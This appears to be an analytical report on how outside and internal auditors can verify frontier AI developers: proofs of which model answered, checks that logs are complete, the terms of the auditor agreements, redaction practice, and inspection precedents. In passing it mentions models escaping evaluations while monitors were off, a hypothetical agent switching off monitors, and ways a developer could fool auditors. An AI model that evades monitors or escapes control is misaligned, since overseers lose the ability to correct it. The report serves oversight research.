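If a model is already on sale, an auditor can send the same prompts to the version provided for the audit and, through an ordinary customer account, to the version on sale, then compare the answers. Because answers vary at random, the auditor needs many of them and could still miss a small difference between the versions. This check doesn't work for internal models, which matter most in an audit of how a developer uses AI inside the company.

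A more exact check is to run the model again on a machine the auditor trusts and see whether it gives the same answer. But the same model can give different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the result. In the 16-bit arithmetic that AI chips often use, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, while adding 2 once gives 2,050. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order than it would for a single request, and a tiny difference can change a word in the answer.

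Auditors have therefore tended to accept approximate matches. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance, for example by hiding messages in the outputs, modifying the software or mixing unreported work in with the reported requests. Cankaya found that common software for running models is deterministic, which means it gives identical results under identical conditions, though the results change when the conditions do. So an auditor who can recreate the conditions, including which requests the server handled together, could insist on an exact match.

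Rerunning the model takes about as much compute as the first run, but the machine doing the checking needs a copy of the weights. For an audit, that machine could be in the developer's building, with the auditor controlling its software.

### Cryptographic proofs of which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer without giving the checker a copy. The newest system is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify whether developers comply with agreements to slow AI development.

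FlashProve works in four steps:

1. The developer computes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that would no longer match if the weights changed, and publishes it.
2. The model answers a prompt in the usual way.
3. The developer's computer generates a proof that the committed weights produced this answer.
4. The auditor's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

For each prompt, the auditor gets an answer with a proof attached. The proof is a zkSNARK, which is short compared with the calculation it verifies and reveals nothing about the weights. This prevents anyone from swapping models undetected and requires no outside copy of the weights.

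*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. On one H100, a chip widely used for AI, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

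These proofs were far slower until recently. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary use, and proposed checks that need less computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, likewise sought a lighter kind of proof because existing ones took too much computation to generate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

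A 72-fold overhead is too much for every customer's request, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At the published speed, proving 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 26 hours. The auditor doesn't even have to check them all. Suppose a developer secretly uses a different model for 1% of requests. If the auditor picks 300 requests at random after the developer has answered them, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

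1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Generating those 300 proofs would take about 47 minutes. Proofs for a frontier model with more active parameters would take longer, but generating a sample of them would probably still be practical.

Proofs conflict with limits on outgoing data. The 300 proofs total 5.6 gigabytes, which would take six and a half days to send at 10 kilobytes per second. The developer would have to send them through a separate, faster channel or let the auditor bring in a computer to check them on site.

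FlashProve is still a prototype, and Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress". The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main security properties. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs might not match exactly. Anthropic doesn't promise that they do, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

A larger gap is that proving which weights answered the auditor does not prove which weights the company uses. A developer could commit to a well-behaved model, prove every answer it gives the auditor, and run another model for its own research. To rule this out, the auditor must be able to demand proofs for requests chosen at random from the company's real traffic. The proofs cover only the model's calculation, so a filter that redirects prompts before they reach the model, such as the one used with Claude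 Fable 5, needs separate inspection.

### Checking that a log is complete

A proof about a model's answers cannot show that a log is complete. Entries may be missing because someone removed them or because nobody recorded the events.

Developers can make deletions and edits to the logs detectable. Each time the logging system adds an entry, it computes a fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint. The auditor periodically saves the latest fingerprint. If anyone later deletes or edits an entry, every fingerprint after it will no longer match the auditor's copies. This works only from the day the auditor starts keeping copies, so auditors would want to set it up well before they need the logs.

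Events that never reached the log are harder to find. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations from which its models escaped in 2026, so a complete list of those monitors' alerts would have contained nothing about the escape. Auditors can compare the log with records that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as a cloud provider's bills. If the company paid for far more computing than the logged work would need, the log is incomplete. Auditors can also ask staff in different teams which systems the models run on and check that each system appears in the log.

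An auditor can also test the log by planting an event. With the company's permission, the auditor has a model do something that a monitor should flag, at a time the logging team doesn't know, and then looks for it in the log. The event has to resemble behaviour a developer might want to hide, because a log could record harmless errors and still omit embarrassing ones.

Finally, auditors should choose for themselves which days, projects and transcripts to read. Transluce's agreement allows it to review "select" evaluations. An auditor who sees only what the developer selects can judge those items but not how typical they are. Even honest developers overlook things, as Anthropic did when it first reviewed its cybersecurity tests.

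### Internal audit as a substitute

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by having its own staff do the checking. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how this might work in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. An internal audit department reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's controls do what managers think they do. Listed companies and financial firms routinely have one. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that frontier developers had any assurance, internal or external, that covered the whole company's governance and controls.

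Internal auditors can in principle see everything, including weights, code, logs and incident records. They use the company's own accounts and laptops and report their findings to the board. The developer does not have to rely on another organisation's security, and the auditors have no competing clients to whom they could pass hints. There is still some risk, because each person with broad access is a target and may later join a rival. Gomez and colleagues therefore also discuss giving internal auditors different tiers of access, isolated rooms for sensitive material, and access that expires or is rate-limited.

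Internal audit is better suited to checking a developer's systems and governance than to testing its models. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and logging, and audits of governance, such as who can halt a release. Ordinary auditing skills transfer well to systems and governance, and findings about them stay valid longer. Testing a model takes scarce specialists, and the results soon go out of date as the model and attacks on it change. An internal team could therefore check continuously that logs are complete, while outside specialists test for misalignment.

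Internal auditors are not independent, because their salaries, promotions and perhaps shares depend on the company whose product they examine. Reporting to the board protects them from managers who dislike a finding, but not from a board that wants the model released. An internal team also cannot compare its company with other developers.

Gomez and colleagues consider two ways for a company to bring in outsiders. It can outsource the whole audit function, which they expect to raise fewer concerns about independence but expose more information. Or it can keep a chief audit executive on staff who hires outside specialists for particular jobs and decides what each may see. They favour this hybrid because it gives the company flexibility over access while adding some external credibility. It would suit a developer worried mainly about leaks, but an employee of the developer would still decide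 what the specialists see.

Internal audit can help an honest board find what its managers have missed. It is weak evidence for outsiders who doubt the company's honesty, because the company appoints the auditors and can keep their findings private.

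## What access agreements let auditors see and publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside auditors the freedom to publish what they find, which internal auditors lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose central paragraph Gyges quotes. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded auditors "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The auditors would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He suggested METR as an auditor and compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside some banks.

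Amodei also said auditors should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman offered access like an employee's. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter as a reply to these offers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

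Under the pledges, a company could remove every figure from an auditor's report, leave the conclusion alone, and still say it had respected the auditor's editorial independence. "Key findings" might mean the evidence or only the conclusion. The contracts had to specify who decides what is confidential, and whether an auditor may tell readers that something is missing.

### What Reuters reported about the negotiations

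On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what auditors could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. One of the two also described proposals to have employees watch embedded auditors and to stop auditors from working for two developers at once. Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with auditors, said that secrets and evidence of risk can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions.

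Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) draws on anonymous accounts of the negotiations, which are weak evidence of what either side finally accepted. But according to the article, the companies confirmed part of the story. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information. The article also says that editorial restrictions were part of the negotiations until October. A company can make a pledge sincerely and still bargain hard over its wording, so the agreements themselves are a better guide than the opening positions.

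The proposed ban on serving two developers does not seem to have been adopted, at least for whole organisations, because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Other METR staff were still working at Anthropic that week. The companies could still forbid any one person from working at both.

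### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its terms two days after the Reuters report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

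Anthropic's other auditors get less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic, Accenture's tasks include alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. If Anthropic counts Accenture as a new evaluator, as seems likely, Accenture would need Anthropic's approval to release an unfavourable finding about alignment.

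OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November. It negotiated the scope of each project separately. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | Anthropic with its other auditors | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Less than METR's | A scope agreed with each organisation |
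| Staffing | Six METR employees | Accenture's work led by Faculty; Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Includes six Apollo staff for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic reviews reports by new evaluators | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR publishes after settling any redactions | Publication waits for Anthropic's approval | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
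| Veto | None | In effect, yes, where Anthropic must approve the report | None announced; auditors publish independently |

A veto lets a company suppress an auditor's conclusion, whereas a right to redact allows the conclusion to be published, but possibly without the evidence for it. The broader the right to redact, the closer it comes to a veto. Nearly everything an embedded auditor learns is non-public, so a company that could remove any non-public information could in principle remove almost the whole report. Auditors therefore also need the right to state their overall conclusion and to tell readers when evidence is missing.

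Delaying publication can be better than redacting a finding that would help an attacker. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A company needs time to fix such vulnerabilities before anyone publishes them, but has much less reason to keep them secret afterward. A short delay does less to protect a training method, which may stay valuable for longer.

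Delay can also make audit findings less useful, because each finding describes a particular model at a particular time. If a developer replaces its main internal model every three months and postpones a report by three months, readers learn about a model the company has already replaced. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an auditor that hopes for another invitation may find it hard to refuse. With a fixed maximum delay, the company would know how long it had to make repairs, and nobody could postpone the report until the finding no longer mattered.

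None of these terms gives auditors a right to return. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He made this argument before the company announced its terms, and the promise not to veto reports only partly addresses it. METR can publish an unwelcome report, but Anthropic can decide afterwards whether to let METR's staff back in. The more a project depends on skills and tools built for one company, the more the threat of losing access would matter, even if nobody mentioned it.

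Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also says there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. METR has other funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Accenture is less clearly independent, since it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI.

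Good access terms are also of little use to auditors who can't do the work. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are particularly useful when a company restricts what auditors may publish. If the auditor can release the test itself, others can run it on public models, even if the results from internal models stay secret.

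### Facts that auditors learn from staff

Some of what auditors report comes from conversations, and they often have no record to check it against. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI has a rule on attesting to such facts, that is, formally confirming that they are true and taking responsibility for the statement.

Suppose an engineer tells an auditor that the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model. The auditor has inspected three of the systems that run the model but doesn't know how many others exist. If the report repeats the engineer's remark, readers may think the auditor verified it, but leaving it out would deprive them of information that matters. An attested statement is a compromise that lets the report say that the company confirmed full coverage and that the auditor checked three systems.

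Attestation makes it riskier for a company to mislead an auditor, because a statement the company has formally confirmed is harder to explain away as a misunderstanding than an engineer's offhand remark. It also lets the company correct honest mistakes before publication.

Confirmation from someone senior does not show that a statement is true, because that person may sincerely confirm something that others in the company know to be wrong. In July 2026, the OpenAI leaders who handled an outage did not know the significance of what an internal team had seen in May, so a confirmation from them at the time could have been honest but badly mistaken. Auditors still need logs and other records where they exist.

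If a company must confirm facts before they go in a report, it could also keep awkward ones out by declining to confirm them. For example, an engineer might tell an auditor that a monitor failed, and a manager might then decline to confirm it. The auditor should then be free to look for other evidence and to report that the company declined. Staff also need protection, because an unusual detail may reveal who supplied it even if the auditor omits the name.

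METR takes a related approach in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR (2025) says it received non-public evidence as existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from important employees. It tries to mark where this evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they could not reach from the public evidence alone.

### How an auditor and a company redact a report

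Developers redact both their own risk reports and reports written by auditors. A developer may give an auditor the full text of its own report and publish a shortened version, which lets the auditor judge the redactions as an outsider. If the auditor wrote the report, the developer is removing the auditor's own evidence, and the auditor has to explain the gaps without revealing what was in them.

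For an auditor's report, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The auditor writes a full version, including the confidential evidence for each conclusion.
2. The company marks the passages it wants to remove and gives its reasons.
3. The auditor checks the requests against the agreement and suggests substitutes, such as a range in place of an exact number.
4. The auditor rereads the shortened version and works out which conclusions no longer have enough support in the text.
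5. The auditor publishes the report with a note on what is missing and whether it mattered.

The table shows how an invented finding might change along the way.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Full report | "AI agents ran 60% of the company's experiments without human review. In a sample of 2,000 of these experiments, an agent switched off a monitor in 14. All 14 involved a new way of generating training data." |
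| Company's request | Remove the 60% figure and the description of the work, because rivals could learn how far the company has automated its research and which method it is trying. |
| Published report | "AI agents ran some of the company's experiments without human review. In a sample of 2,000 of these experiments, an agent switched off a monitor in 14." |
| Auditor's note | "The company removed the share of experiments that agents ran and the kind of work involved in the 14 cases. Our view that the problem is concentrated in one area depends on the removed evidence." |

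The published version still gives the rate, 14 in 2,000 or 0.7%, but readers can no longer estimate how many times agents switched off a monitor in total. If the company ran 100,000 experiments, the full report implies that agents ran 60,000 of them and switched off a monitor about 420 times. Someone with only the published version knows that the number is below 700, but not whether it is ten or several hundred. They also can't tell whether the company could solve the problem by stopping one project.

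The auditor could recover some of this by asking to publish a range. Readers told "between half and three-quarters" could place the total between 350 and 525, while rivals would learn little more than that the company relies heavily on agents. The description of the work can't be given as a range, so the auditor has to use a more general category or leave it out.

The note can itself reveal a secret. If it mentioned that the company had removed a passage about a new way of generating training data, rivals would learn what the redaction was supposed to hide. In November 2026, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without disclosing sensitive information. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and other descriptions in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

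In its November reports on Anthropic, METR applied two rules from the approach to transparency it had described in October 2026. METR may disclose whether the company used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. These rules prevent a company from quietly redacting the support for a conclusion, but they don't let readers check the conclusion themselves.

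For its May 2026 report on four developers, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This method leaves out any non-public fact the company doesn't approve, whereas ordinary redaction removes only what the company objects to. A busy company may fail to approve something harmless through careless review, so an auditor should prefer a rule that makes the company identify what it wants to remove.

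Cotra, writing for herself rather than for METR, thinks auditors should do more than disclose redactions. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust auditors not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust auditors' judgement on hard scientific questions. METR published an appendix on the methods it used to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Whether readers can do this is a useful test for any redacted report, although only people who saw the missing evidence can fully apply it.

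### METR's record on redactions

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 is an early example of redactions that did little harm. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, said METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and background on an interim report that it had shared with OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

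Sato also thought review before publication was reasonable because METR did not intend the evaluation as robust, formal oversight. This reason is weaker for the embedded audits of 2026, which Amodei presented as the main way to verify whether companies keep commitments to slow down. A company's control over the evidence matters more when others rely on the result to enforce a promise.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage assessed the risk that a model might covertly undermine the people and organisations using it. METR (2025) reviewed the report and concluded that its redactions were "justified on balance" by Anthropic's public reasons, and that the public version accurately indicated the redactions. METR obtained additional evidence during the review, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

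That verdict is useful because METR had read the redacted material, could compare it with Anthropic's reasons for removing it, and had no obvious need to defend the redactions. But the endorsement was qualified ("on balance") and covered only one report. METR might not accept the same reasons for removing different evidence.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version Anthropic shared on 11 February, which METR thought generally represented the evidence clearly, though it wanted more analysis in some places. METR then reviewed a revised version dated 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first, because that one assessed the report as METR originally received it.

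Publishing both was a good decision. If an auditor reviews only a corrected report, readers may never learn that the company's first attempt had problems, and may overestimate how well the company would do without an auditor.

METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and the company's stated reasons. It sorted five redactions by reason and had a reservation about one. Itemised judgements like this are more informative than a general statement that a company's redactions were reasonable, because readers can see that the auditor considered each decision and was willing to disagree.

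A report can also omit evidence without any visible redaction. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of another Anthropic risk report. The section had no marked redactions, but METR's review relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not review Anthropic's decisions to leave that evidence out. A reader who saw no redactions might have wrongly concluded that everything important was public.

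The four-company report of the same month was more reassuring. METR said that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise, so readers have to check for individual notes before relying on that statement. Still, METR was able to publish a joint assessment of four competitors that mostly did not depend on hidden evidence.

On 20 October, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who wrote the review, said that Anthropic had redacted nothing from it. But they had worked only from the company's internal report, so the lack of redactions is weak evidence of what Anthropic would remove from a review based on training records and raw logs.

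The largest redactions came two weeks later, on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and a review of the related section of the August risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both. That right was broader than the narrow redactions allowed by the October agreement, possibly because METR had begun this project in August.

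In the shorter review, METR could describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. In the main assessment, METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers, a reason it gave again in its later letter to Parliament.

METR said that much of the missing evidence could be read in more than one way, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what it meant. It did not claim that publishing the evidence would settle the matter. This uncertainty is at least as good a reason to seek a second opinion as it is to think, as Anthropic might, that publication would add little.

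White (2026) told the House of Commons committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and called the difficulty of checking METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR did not badly misread the data. But it can't replace an outside check, because both worked from the same evidence that outsiders could not see.

The reports from 2025 and late 2026 are too different to show a steady decline from justified redactions to excessive ones. In 2025 METR judged cuts to Anthropic's report, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic cut METR's report. The later project also gave METR much more access to information that rivals would like to have, about computing, staffing and internal performance, so there was more that might need redacting.

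The proportion of evidence that a company removes is therefore a poor measure of its openness. Suppose one auditor sees ten important pieces of evidence and publishes nine, while another sees 50 and publishes 20. The second company has removed 60% of the evidence instead of 10%, yet readers get more than twice as much. They cannot tell, however, whether the 30 missing pieces support the same conclusions as the 20 they can read.

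### What readers can conclude from a verdict without the evidence

A reader who has only the auditor's verdict can still learn something from it, depending on how reliable the auditor is. Suppose that a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. An honest auditor with full access would call a low-risk model low-risk 90% of the time, and would mistakenly give a high-risk model the same verdict 20% of the time. If the auditor reports a low risk, the chance that this is correct is

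0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%.

Now suppose the reader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the auditor is too friendly to the company and would report a low risk whatever the evidence showed. A low-risk model then gets a favourable verdict with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.925, and a high-risk model with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.4. The chance that a favourable verdict is correct falls to

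0.925 / (0.925 + 0.4) = 70%.

The possibility of a friendly auditor doesn't make an unfavourable verdict less credible, because only an honest auditor would give one. The chance that the model really is high-risk is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, with or without that possibility. Redactions therefore reduce the credibility of reassuring verdicts more than that of alarming ones. This would change if the reader suspected that the auditor had a motive to exaggerate, such as wanting attention.

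| Verdict | If the auditor is certainly honest | If there is a one-in-four chance that the auditor is too friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 82% likely to be correct | 70% likely to be correct |
| High risk | 89% likely to be correct | 89% likely to be correct |

The probabilities are invented, but the same reasoning applies to METR's November reports. Readers who doubt METR's independence have reason to give less weight to its agreement with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. METR also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that view is harder to attribute to friendliness because it was less convenient for Anthropic.

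The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is harder to classify as favorable or unfavorable to the company. It was awkward because Anthropic had publicly put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". But rapid progress may also appeal to investors, so a reader can't assume that Anthropic would have preferred a lower number. Reuters notes that the AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

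Some of the evidence for the estimate is public, so readers don't have to rely entirely on METR's judgement. They can see the benchmark results and how the estimate changes under different methods of analysis. This evidence shows that the pace probably increased, but not exactly how much. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

The cause of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if progress doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the gain, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the overall pace rose to 1.3 times the old rate, and 2.6 if it tripled. All three results assume the 80% figure, which is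 also a rough judgement. A government deciding whether to slow AI research would need to know which result is closest, and it can't learn that from the published report.

Negative findings are especially hard to assess without the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists as one of METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. He calls Anthropic's redactions on this point unfortunate. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is alarming if it looked closely at every likely one, but means much less if it could examine only a few. Readers need to know which areas an auditor examined, and the auditor can often tell them without disclosing confidential details.

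Readers can draw firmer conclusions when the auditor says that a finding does not depend on redacted evidence, because the public text should then support the finding by itself, and any expert can check whether it does. When a finding does depend on redacted evidence, readers should treat it as expert testimony. It may be good testimony, but its value depends on the auditor's competence, independence and past accuracy, and a second expert can't correct a mistake that isn't visible in the published text or data.

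A second auditor could check that kind of finding in confidence. In the example above, if a second auditor with the same reliability also reported a low risk, the chance that the verdict was correct would rise from 70% to 84%, assuming the two auditors' mistakes and loyalties were independent. The improvement would be smaller if both relied on the same summaries from the company or hoped for more work from the company. The company would also have to show the second auditor the evidence it most wants to protect.

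## How regulated industries are inspected without publishing their secrets

Companies in many industries already show outsiders evidence that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues mention financial auditors, potential buyers of a company, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, whom companies hire to find flaws by breaking into their systems. Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Critics conclude that AI developers have no good reason to refuse what banks and drug makers accept. But most of these inspections rely on legal powers that METR and similar auditors don't have, and several have led to leaks.

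### Examiners who work inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. According to its staff handbook, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), examiners work full time at the largest and most complex banks. An examiner-in-charge leads the work at each one, and the OCC rotates examiners-in-charge periodically, partly to keep them objective. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* describes a review by foreign regulators, invited by the OCC, that recommended no longer basing examiners at the biggest banks.

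The law allows examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs. The bank does not choose them or set the scope of their work, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Some of what examiners request resembles what an AI auditor would want. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a guide from a financial industry association, lists network diagrams, penetration test results, designs for new products, and the banks' own AI models with their data sources and validation records.

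Banks, like their examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), must keep examination findings confidential. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), nobody may disclose non-public OCC information without the agency's approval or a federal court order, with limited exceptions. A bank therefore can't publish its own examination report, even if the report is favorable.

Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job. The next section of the Code sets the same maximum sentence for bank examiners, "public or private", who disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for its loans. Congress has therefore already made it a crime for some private inspectors to disclose a narrow range of confidential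 information.

For a year after leaving their agency, senior bank examiners also may not knowingly take pay from certain banks they examined or certain related companies, under the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1820* gives the penalties as a ban from banking of up to five years and a fine of up to $250,000. The rule discourages examiners from going easy on a future employer, but it does little to protect trade secrets, because an examiner can still work for a competitor of the bank right away. AI developers worry mostly about competitors, so copying the rule would not help them much.

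The OCC now considers its secrecy rules too strict. OCC (2026) proposed in August to let banks share examination material without prior approval in six situations, such as merger talks with a partner who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The agency would also release requested records that are at least 25 years old unless it had good cause not to. It would delete a reference to criminal penalties that, in its view, discourages lawful disclosure, but the separate offence for federal employees would remain.

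The OCC still wants to protect recent material, because a leak could drive away customers or start a bank run, and banks that feared leaks would tell examiners less. AI developers can fairly make the same argument about candour that the OCC, itself an inspector, makes about banks.

### Reviewers who read drug applications

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States unless it gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results, a list of the drug's ingredients, and a description of how it makes and tests the product. FDA staff review this material and can inspect the factories.

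The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to reveal a trade secret learned through the FDA's powers, or to use one for personal advantage. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The FDA reviews competing companies' applications, so its staff learn secrets from nearly every drug maker. The agency could not do this work under the rule that AI developers reportedly proposed for their auditors, which would bar an auditor from serving two rivals.

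The FDA also restricts its staff's investments in the companies it regulates, but staff can break these rules. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, used a confidential agency database to learn about approval decisions before investors did, and traded on them. His trades produced about $3.7 million in profits and avoided losses, and in 2012 a court sentenced him to five years in prison. Auditors of AI developers could face the same temptation once those companies go public.

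The public learns much more from a drug review than from a bank examination. After approving a new drug, the FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments with the trade secrets removed. Outside doctors can read why the reviewers thought the drug worked and where they disagreed, but rivals don't learn how to make it. The FDA can withhold the manufacturing details because doctors can judge a trial without them. An AI auditor often can't judge a model's test results without knowing how it was trained, because the training may be the reason to doubt them.

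Drug makers also have protections that don't depend on secrecy. A patent stops rivals from selling a copy of the drug, and for several years US law prevents makers of generic versions from relying on the original company's trial data. A developer with a secret training method rarely has anything comparable, so it may lose more of its advantage if the method leaks.

### Managed access at weapons sites

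Some sites hold secrets that inspectors must not learn, such as the design of a military system unrelated to the inspection. Arms-control treaties deal with this through managed access, which lets the site restrict what inspectors see but requires it to satisfy them by other means.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has especially detailed rules. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit plants that member states have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. It may, however, take measures such as these:

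- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit chemical tests to whether substances listed in the treaty, or their breakdown products, are present;
- have inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms to enter, instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

The state must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. In the Convention's first 25 years no state requested a challenge inspection, so governments had tried these rules only in exercises.

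Nuclear inspectors have dealt with disputes over commercial secrets. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider inspection rights, allows managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, as long as the agency can still give credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Brazil had not signed the Protocol, but it raised the same issue in 2004 when it screened off the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. After months of negotiation, the agency agreed that Brazil could keep parts of the centrifuges hidden if inspectors could check the pipes and connections around them. This was enough because the inspectors needed to account for the uranium, not learn how the centrifuges worked.

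In a joint research project on dismantling nuclear warheads, Britain and Norway built a device called an information barrier. It measures the radiation from a closed container and shows a green or red light depending on whether the contents pass a test. The inspector never sees the measurements, which could reveal the weapon's design. As with secure hardware enclaves, both sides have to trust the device and agree on the test beforehand.

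A developer could use managed access to keep secret how it scores a model's answers during training. The auditor could write a program that searches the scoring code and reports only whether the score ever depends on the chain of thought. The result would settle one important question about the model's incentives and reveal little else. But the auditor would have to think of that question without reading the code, which might have suggested it.

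Selective access has a cost that is easier to calculate. Suppose a developer has 50 training runs, three of which rewarded some dangerous behaviour, and the auditor may choose any ten to examine. With a random choice, the chance of finding at least one of the three is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 50%.

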